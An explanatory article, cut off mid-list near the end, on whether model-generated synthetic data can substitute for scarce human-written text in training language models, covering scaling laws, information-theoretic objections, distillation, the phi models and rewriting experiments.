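# Can synthetic data replace scarce human text in training language models?

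## The shortage of human text and the dispute over synthetic data

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn mostly from text that people wrote, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The supply is finite, and training sets have grown much faster than people write. Researchers use the term *data wall* for the point at which training needs more good human text than developers can get. One proposed way past it is *synthetic data*, training text that a model generates wholly or in part. AI companies already use a great deal of it. It is less clear whether synthetic data can replace human text, partly because results vary with how developers make it, and partly because a theorem of information theory seems to imply that it can't.

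### Pretraining and the Chinchilla formula

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. Software cuts a huge body of text into *tokens*, short units that are often words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, count one token as about 0.8 of an English word. The model reads the tokens in order and, at each place, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages of training build on what the model learned in pretraining to turn it into an assistant.

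*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is one bit; if it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024, the loss is ten bits. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, so lower is better. A good predictor can also be used to store text in fewer bits, which is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large corpus. Some researchers divide the total number of bits by the text's length in bytes and report *bits per byte*, which lets them compare models that split text into tokens differently.

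In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with the loss measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms) instead of bits.

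The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explained what this meant in a 2022 essay, *chinchilla's wild implications*. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, the model-size term is about 0.05 and the data term about 0.25. A larger model could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.05, while more text could lower it by up to 0.25. Yet the industry had been spending its money on larger models. Hoffmann's team had tested the benefit of more data with a model they named Chinchilla. As *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts, Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same computing budget, and performed better.

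*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that Hoffmann's fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had added to the error. With the corrected constants, Gopher's model-size term is still about 0.05, but its data term falls to about 0.13, which weakens the argument without overturning it. The rounded 2022 constants also implied that even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would have done slightly worse than Chinchilla, whereas with the corrected constants it would have done slightly better (a loss of about 1.95 against 1.97).

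*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under a series of perturbations and confirmed its practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, and so to double the text whenever the model doubles in size. The computing power needed for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a hundred times the computing power should want roughly ten times the text.

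### How much text is left

The standard estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In June 2024 they put the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. They forecast, with 80% confidence, that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

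The same group made an earlier version of this forecast in 2022, when they wrongly expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that a model can benefit from several passes over the same text, which multiplied it by another two to five.

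At the end of 2026 the window has opened, but outsiders can't tell whether the leading developers have hit the limit, because those companies mostly keep the size of their training sets secret. There are hints that some are close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure for high-quality public text, about 10 trillion tokens, and says training sets are already approaching it. Epoch's own 2022 estimate was about the same size, so much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of high quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that the largest models are trained on up to a hundred times more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, which allows a model to be smaller and cheaper to run. In Epoch's projections, developers who overtrained that heavily would have used up the stock by 2025.

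Pretraining loss at OpenAI has recently fallen faster, whereas a severe shortage of human text should have slowed its fall. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures that Pachocki had released for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Anthropic's loss has also kept falling, as shown in the curve that Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

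These figures can't show whether synthetic data produced the gains, because a loss curve for finished models does not separate the effect of generated text from that of larger models, more computing power or better algorithms. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of ordinary research gains at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the held-out sample is small and that a change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens may have distorted the early part of the curve. The sample is also all code, so the curve is weak evidence about prose. The figures are still evidence against the idea that a shortage of text has already brought pretraining to a halt.

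### The case for generated text

Synthetic data comes in three main kinds. In *distillation*, a stronger model writes text for a weaker one to learn from. In *rewriting*, a model restates existing human documents in another form, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. In the third kind, a model produces many answers to a problem and a *verifier*, such as a program test or a proof checker, rejects the bad ones. Some authors use "synthetic data" more broadly, for any training signal from an automated process, including rewards and scores.

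The argument that such text can get developers past the data wall has three premises:

1. The supply of human text limits how good language models can become.
2. Models can write useful text in any quantity.
3. Training on that text improves a model as human text would.

The first has decent but qualified support. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of yearly public training recipes and yearly public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient in its use of computing power, compared with 3.7 times for better models. The test was tiny by industry standards, and they think data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Developers also have other ways to keep improving models for a while. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the stock of text fixed, making models bigger would yield gains equivalent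 to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. Developers could also train on images and video, which hold far more raw data than text, although a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph.

The second premise is true of quantity, but the word "useful" hides a difficulty that the third premise makes explicit. In the Chinchilla formula, D is the number of tokens, and Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to text from existing collections. It doesn't guarantee that a generated token will lower the loss as much as a human one. A billion copies of the same page would raise D enormously but teach a model almost nothing. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues saw reliable gains from synthetic data only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats how far generated text can pretrain the next models as an open question.

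### The data processing inequality

Sceptics have a reason to doubt the third premise before anyone runs an experiment. Let X be some part of the world, Y a corpus about it, and Z the text that a model generates from Y. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If Z depends on the world only through the corpus, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

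This is the *data processing inequality*. The proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y, which is zero by assumption. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

Suppose the corpus is a diary that records whether it rained in Lisbon on 300 days of a year. A model trained on the diary can write entries for the other 65 days, in any number of styles. Those entries may reflect the season and typical Portuguese weather, but only as far as the model can infer them from the diary. Combining the real and invented entries provides no more information about the rain than the diary alone. Random sampling makes the invented entries more varied, but that variety is unrelated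 to whether it rained.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give the objection its strongest recent form by applying it to a *closed loop*, in which a model trains on its own output and nothing from outside selects or corrects that output. Write Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the successive models. Each one depends on the world only through its predecessor, so

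$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

at every round. The best possible outcome is to lose nothing. In practice each model sees a finite sample and learns it imperfectly, so Li and colleagues expect a real loss each time, and they regard *model collapse*, the decay that other researchers have observed in such loops, as the predicted result.

They also report a case from their own work, in which they trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements. The judge had to infer those requirements itself, and they repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Although the answers stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible. They give no figures, so this is more an illustration than a test, but it shows how a loop can drift with no visible fault at any single step.

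### What can enter from outside

The theorem is correct, and the objection built on it needs two assumptions that real training often breaks. One is that nothing enters from outside. Li and colleagues make this assumption explicit, and their paper is mostly about what happens without it. Let D now stand for the training data and S for an outside signal that affects which generated texts survive. The bound for the trained model Z becomes

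$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The extra term is the information about the world that the signal contains and the data did not. In the diary example, a model writes two entries for each missing day, one wet and one dry, and somebody with the weather service's records deletes the wrong one. The remaining entries carry up to one bit per day about the rain, which came from the records even though a model wrote every word.

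We can judge synthetic data by what outside information shaped it and how much that information adds. The amount can be small. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that a person who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most ten bits of information. A different model can also supply outside information, since its makers may have trained it on private or since-deleted text that isn't available for training the new model.

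Li and colleagues' criterion sets an upper limit but does not guarantee that a model will reach it. They describe their framework as mainly qualitative. It does not predict how much data a given method needs or address what happens when the signal itself contains errors.

Their argument also fits awkwardly with some of their best examples. They count proof checkers among the outside signals that make synthetic data work. But a proof checker is a fixed program, and a large corpus may well contain its complete rules. If it does, the checker's verdict on any proof can be calculated from the corpus alone, so the term I(X;S|D) is zero and, on a strict reading, the checker adds nothing. Yet models learn a great deal of mathematics with the help of such checkers, so something besides the first assumption must be failing.

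### Learners with limited computation

The other assumption is that the learner has unlimited computing power. Mutual information does not depend on how much work it takes to derive a fact from the data, so anyone who holds the data counts as already holding every fact that follows from it, even if the derivation would take centuries.

Gwern uses chess to show why this matters. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they fix the best move (or the equally good best moves) in every position, because a player who could search every continuation to the end would find it. Once the rules are given, no uncertainty about the best move remains for a collection of games to reduce. Suppose Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, plays many games, and a language model is trained on the transcripts. The model learns to play good fast chess without searching ahead. By the inequality, it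 has learned nothing that the rules did not already contain. It gained the results of the engine's calculations, compressed into a form it can apply at once. A model with only the rules would have had to do that searching itself, and could not have.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure this kind of gain. They start from a learner that can run only programs within a time limit T. Among those programs they look for the one that describes the data Y most compactly, counting both the length of the program P and the bits still needed to encode the data with its help:

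$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(Y)}\right]$$

The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that this learner can extract. The remaining bits are noise to this learner. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because no program beats guessing, and neither does a string that alternates 0 and 1, because a very short program captures it completely. High epiplexity requires rich patterns that the learner can find. Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and, in their simpler method, measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A long, large decline in loss means that the network learned a lot of structure.

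The researchers tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based only on each cell's own state and those of its two neighbours. They started rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models mastered the task almost immediately, so there was little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and the output was noise to them. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are deterministic, so in the classical sense none of them adds any information to the starting row. They are also equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a learner with limited computing power could use.

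This shows that the inequality isn't a general proof that generated text is worthless. The third premise still doesn't hold, since rule 30 took as much computation as rule 54 and the models learned nothing from it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in, not whether that structure helps with a particular task, so a large body of consistent falsehoods could score well. Chess is also a favourable case because its rules determine everything. Much of what people want from a language model is more like the Lisbon diary, where no amount of computing power can recover the weather on a day that nobody recorded.

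## Text written by a stronger model

In distillation, a *teacher* model writes text and a *student* model trains on it. The teacher can pass on knowledge from text that the student never saw. But the student may learn little more than the teacher's style of answering, and in early experiments researchers had trouble telling whether a student had gained knowledge or only copied that style.

### Knowledge or the habit of following instructions

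The standard recipe began without a stronger teacher. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, to train GPT-3 itself. The model had been through pretraining and nothing else. Given an instruction, it usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not know when to stop. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 example tasks, each with an instruction and a sample answer, and then ran a loop:

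1. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, at first all human and later six human and two generated, and GPT-3 wrote new ones in the same vein.
2. GPT-3 wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with an example input where the task needed one. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to fit, because otherwise the inputs leaned towards one answer. (Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct ones.)
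3. A filter threw out instructions worded too much like an existing one, tasks involving images, and examples with obvious faults, such as an answer that only repeated the input. The remaining tasks joined the pool.

This produced about 52,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* GPT-3 on them, meaning they continued its training on this much smaller, specialised set.

When one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Yet training on such examples raised GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained with human-written examples and private user data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 can hardly have learned much about the world from its own answers, since so many were wrong, but it learned how to respond to instructions. A second test,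 on 252 practical requests, fits this explanation, because the gains almost stopped after 16,000 instructions. Still, when a later InstructGPT rewrote the answers, the resulting model did 10% better on those requests.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used a simplified version of the recipe in *Alpaca*, with that same later model as the teacher and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA as the student. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. The test requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, mostly required fluent writing. Alpaca seemed more prone than its teacher to make things up, and it said Tanzania's capital was Dar es Salaam, which had not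 been the capital since 1974.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such results reflected more than style. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including those in about 50,000 shared conversations. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

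Results on factual tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about the sort of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20% before the training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training had changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when given the same prompt again. Crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

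Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and light fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining text. Training a student model to repeat facts it doesn't know may even teach it to guess.

They had more success imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task. After training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, the same LLaMA model scored 27%. They take this as evidence that distilling one skill is much easier than copying a whole model. But 6,000 answers cover very little of Wikipedia, so part of the gain may come from learning to give the brief answers that the test requires.

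### The synthetic textbooks of phi-1

All of these students met the teacher's text late and in small amounts. At Microsoft Research, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, put it into pretraining. Their model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote short programs in the language Python. It learned from three sets of data:

- About 6 billion tokens of human-written code and discussion, selected from over 35 billion. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 samples for their value to a student learning to code, and a simple classifier trained on those ratings sorted the rest.
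- Just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5.
- About 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also by GPT-3.5, which the team kept for fine-tuning.

The textbooks and exercises needed variety, but a model asked repeatedly for a coding textbook tends to produce the same concepts and solutions with small changes. The researchers varied the prompts, setting different topics and intended readers for the textbooks and different function names for the exercises. They took the idea from an earlier project, TinyStories, in which each prompt for a children's story included random words the story had to use.

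HumanEval, the main test, has 164 problems. Each gives the description of a Python function, and the model has to write code that passes a set of tests. The scores at each step help to separate the causes of phi-1's success:

| Parameters | Training data | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Unfiltered human code | 12.19% |
| 350 million | Filtered human code | 17.68% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% |
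| 350 million | The same, then exercises | 45% |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks | 29% |
| 1.3 billion | The same, then exercises (phi-1) | 50.6% |

In the smaller model, better selection of human code raised the test score more than twice as much as the synthetic textbooks did. The exercises were the smallest of the three sets, but they raised the score far more than either of the others at both model sizes. They also had the same form as the test, a function description followed by working code.

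GPT-3.5 scored 47%, so phi-1 had outperformed the model that wrote its exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues consider this plausible on a narrow task. GPT-3.5 had to handle every kind of request, whereas phi-1 could use all its capacity for Python and had trained on human code as well as about 880,000 exercises. A student model also doesn't necessarily make mistakes as often as its teacher. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem correctly six times in ten and makes a different mistake each of the other times, the correct method is the most common pattern, and a student that learns it could be right more than six times in ten.

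A less flattering explanation is that the exercises contained altered versions of HumanEval's problems. Gunasekar and colleagues raised this possibility and ran three checks. A search for shared runs of 13 words found four matches, all coincidental. A separate team then wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52%, which the researchers took as strong support for its HumanEval result. However, StarCoder, an open model about twelve times as large, scored 51% on the new problems. On HumanEval, it had scored 34% to phi-1's 51%. GPT-4 gave partial credit, so the two scales are not directly comparable, but phi-1's lead had nearly disappeared.

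For the last check, the team deleted exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model. The score stayed at 50.6% with the lightest pruning and fell to between 45.1% and 46.3% with heavier pruning, which removed up to 40% of the exercises. Those lower scores were below GPT-3.5's 47% but still above StarCoder's best of 41.5%, so the approach had produced a very good small model. However, much of phi-1's advantage lay in problems similar to its exercises. On the 48 problems that had no close match among the exercises even by the loosest standard, the original phi-1 solved 29.2% and StarCoder solved 31.2%.

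### From phi-1 to phi-4

Microsoft then applied the method to general knowledge and common sense. For phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the team generated about 20 billion more tokens of textbook-like text from 20,000 chosen topics. The only human text in the training data was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

The series later moved back towards human text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of those tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Original web pages supplied 15%, code (partly synthetic) 20%, and books, papers and similar sources 10%. The synthetic part contained only 290 billion different tokens, each used almost 14 times.

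phi-4's main teacher was GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (56.1% against 50.6%), and on MATH, a set of competition problems (80.4% against 74.6%). It also did well on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after the team had finished collecting training data, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation for its strength in mathematics.

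Phi-4 surpassed GPT-4o partly through methods other than copying its text. Abdin and colleagues built many of the synthetic documents from carefully chosen human passages, ran generated code to check that it worked, and settled uncertain answers by majority vote. On GPQA, phi-4 took the lead only at the end of training. It scored 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, still below GPT-4o, and was then trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Using known correct answers to find the choices that led to success or failure raised the score to 53.6%. Having GPT-4o judge whole responses instead raised it to 52.4%, so a teacher's judgements can improve a student beyond the level it reached by training on the teacher's written answers. The two methods together gave 56.1%.

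But phi-4 did much worse than GPT-4o on factual recall, scoring 3.0 against 39.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Abdin and colleagues object that the scoring is unfair to phi-4, because they trained it to decline questions it could not answer and the test gives a higher score to a model that guesses. That is a reasonable defence of phi-4's behaviour, but they also acknowledge that it was very rarely able to answer correctly. Its size explains some of the low score, since a comparable 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored only 5.4.

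A better-controlled experiment in the same report also points to the synthetic text. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model of nearly the same size whose training data also included ordinary web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Replacing half the data with rewritten web pages cut that deficit to 7.7 points. These results led the team to reconsider how much web text phi-4 needed. The team also found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and that small errors in the human source passages could badly damage the documents generated from them.

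### A large model without synthetic pretraining text

A different group at the same company later took the opposite approach. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. The developers pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and code. They used no text from language models at this stage and tried to remove any from their sources.

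The developers left synthetic text out of pretraining mainly because of its expected effect on later training. They argue that a model should learn its abilities instead of inheriting them. Abilities copied through distillation are quicker to acquire, they say, but lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long runs of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through feedback on its own attempts. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the developers describe it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. So a developer can still build a strong model without synthetic pretraining text. Finding out whether such text would have made this model better or worse would require a second model that differed only in that respect.

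The project's data also show where human text is running short. Microsoft AI had 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text and drew only 4.5 trillion training tokens from it. It had just 0.3 trillion tokens of good mathematical text and trained the model on them more than five times on average. It made a little over two passes through its code. Synthetic text has had its clearest successes in mathematics and code, the same areas where Microsoft AI had to repeat its data most.

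Results from small students may not hold for larger ones. In an experiment on an earlier generation of the company's models, the team compared two mixtures of human text, one with extra science and mathematics and one with extra code. The science-heavy mixture gave better predictions of scientific text in small models, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it in a larger model trained on about 20 trillion tokens. The developers suspect that two high-quality but repetitive sources helped small models more than large ones. Generated textbooks could easily have the same weakness, which phi-1 may not have revealed because it was a very small model.

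### Where the gains might level off

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how far synthetic text can improve language models. Its system, SynthLLM, started from about 520,000 web documents on mathematics. One model extracted topics and concepts from the documents, combined them (sometimes across several documents) and wrote new questions. Another, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, wrote the answers, which nobody checked. The result was 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens.

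This worked very well as distillation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the full set scored 71.3% on MATH, compared with 48.9% for Meta's own instruction-following version of the same model and 66.1% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter version. But on Minerva, a set of harder science and mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the larger one, 26.5% to 34.2%.

To predict what more data would do, Qin and colleagues fitted a relative of the Chinchilla formula:

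$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the error rate on MATH, and D is the number of synthetic tokens. D_l is what the model had already learned about mathematics in pretraining, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited synthetic data. B and β set how fast the error falls. Curves fitted to smaller training sets correctly predicted the results on the full 4.5 billion tokens. When extended much further, the curves flatten at around 300 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model would reach 81.6% accuracy at that point, and more than thirteen times as much data would raise it only to 83.2%.

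The figure of 300 billion is therefore a forecast for a training set 67 times larger than any the team used. By the same curves, a 3-billion-parameter model would overtake the 8-billion-parameter one at a trillion tokens, by 83.1% to 82.6%. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to take the exact ceiling seriously. The experiment also tested only fine-tuning on one subject, so it does not give a limit for synthetic text in pretraining.

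Qin and colleagues have firmer evidence on variety. They used different methods to generate up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 documents. Rewording existing questions, or adapting them to different imagined people, soon stopped helping, but recombining the underlying concepts still brought gains at 150 questions per document.

### The developer with no stronger teacher

Distillation works for a developer who is behind. It can teach a small model an assistant's conversational style for a few hundred dollars and, with millions of examples, greatly improve its mathematics. But it can only pass on what some teacher model already has, and Gudibande and colleagues describe imitators as roughly capped by the model they copy. phi-4 did outscore its teacher, GPT-4o, on particular tests, but it had the help of human source material and checked answers, and it remained far below GPT-4o on factual knowledge.

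The developer of the strongest model has fewer options. It can distil that model into smaller ones that cost less to run, which is useful but does not improve the strongest model. A rival's model may be better in some subjects, but the rival may not permit copying. Taori and colleagues noted that OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models. A developer can also train its own teacher models. Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for scientific reasoning, for programming, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in one model. But the specialists gained their extra skill from feedback on their own attempts, not from text written by a stronger model.

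Distillation can only partly relieve the shortage of human text, because the shortage most affects developers who train the largest and most capable models, and they are the least likely to find a stronger model to use as a teacher.

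## Rewriting the human text that exists

A developer with no stronger model to learn from can try to get more out of its human text by rewriting it. A model called the *rewriter* restates each document, perhaps as a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions, and the student trains on both versions. In an example from Yu and Xiong's *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a web page mentions that the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion, came out of the US military in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewriter turns that sentence into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer.

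A student model may gain from a rewritten text even when the rewriter adds no facts. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". A rewrite can state "B is A" directly, so the student doesn't need to infer it. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out this kind of gain.

### Rereading against rewriting

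A simpler alternative to rewriting text is to train on it again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, but by about forty, further passes add very little.

In its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared repeating text with rewriting it. It trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia-style text in three ways and tested the results on SimpleQA, the factual test that phi-4 did so badly on. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.76%, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over ten different rewritten versions gave 28.94%. The first rewrite accounted for about 70% of the total gain. In the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice.

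Yu and Xiong went further and trained the rewriter. They gave student models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends. They rewarded the rewriter for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the student had not yet absorbed. Whenever the student stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated more text. Matching the resulting test scores with a single pass over fresh human text would take 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as matching the scores from simple repetition.

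Before this training, 34.8% of the rewriter's question-and-answer versions and similar conversions were faithful to the source, compared with 96.1% afterwards. Without the faithfulness reward, the smallest model closed 39% of the gap between repeated and fresh text, instead of 79%.

The two larger models did slightly better on average than models trained on the same number of fresh human tokens. This is less surprising given that the rewriter was an existing model that had already trained on far more text than the students, and that the reward for useful text relied on a collection of example tasks. The students gained most on tests of question answering. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 53.9%, below the 56.5% scored by the model trained on fresh text.

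### Mixtures of human and rewritten text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages as clean encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, and by writing textbooks on topics taken from those pages.

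At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text on its own was no better than web text, and textbooks on their own were notably worse. Textbooks helped when they made up a third of the mixture and the budget exceeded about 20 billion tokens, but at two thirds the model did worse than one trained on web text alone. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion when it brought more human text back into the training data for the phi series.

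The size of the speed-up is partly due to a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, so their rewriter was also cleaning up text that most developers would have cleaned or thrown away. But the weak baseline does not easily explain why the mixture needed human text, and that need suggests that rewriting can extend a collection of human text but not replace it.

### The cost of rewriting and the 22-billion-parameter run

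Rewriting also uses computing power that could have gone into training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include this in the budget:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

C is the total number of arithmetic operations. N and N_r are the numbers of parameters in the student and the rewriter, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Rewriting takes about four per parameter for each new token, two to read the source and two to write the rewrite, assuming the rewrite is as long as the original.

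If the rewriter is the same size as the student and rewrites half the training text, the second term is 4 × N × ½ × D = 2ND, so total compute rises by one third, from 6ND to 8ND. A rewriter much smaller than the student adds much less compute. If a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites 32% of the text for a 22-billion-parameter student, total compute rises by less than 2%.

Roberts and colleagues trained that second pair. The rewriter was SmolLM2, an existing small model, and the human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. From runs with at most a thirty-third of the computing power, they forecast that 32% would be the best share, and then tested it against three others:

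| Training text | Average bits per byte | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 1.061 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 59.4% |
| (The rewriter itself) | 0.972 | 60.6% |

The average covers 16 sources of text, and the student with 32% rewrites beat its rewriter on 10 of them. Training the student took about a tenth of the computing power used for SmolLM2. So a rewriter's ability doesn't strictly limit the student's, at least when the student is thirteen times larger and two thirds of its text is human.

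I would not read the drop from 1.061 to 0.983 as the value of restating human text, though.

Nearly half of it comes from two of the sixteen sources: a set of programming languages, and RedPajama, a mixed collection that includes code. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on plenty, so distillation probably explains much of that gain. On C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference (0.827 without them, 0.828 with them). In smaller runs, Roberts and colleagues also tried DCLM, a stronger web collection. The best share fell to about 8% with DCLM, and the estimated gain was 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.08 for FineWeb-Edu.

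### A test close to the data wall

The same researchers also ran an experiment much closer to the position of a leading developer, who has a fixed stock of human text, growing computing power and no better model to borrow. They allowed themselves 5 billion tokens of human text and worked in four steps:

1. They trained a rewriter of the student's size on one pass over the human text.
2. They taught it to follow rewriting instructions with 4,000 examples, about 7 million tokens, written by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2.
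3. The rewriter restated the human documents again and again as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions.
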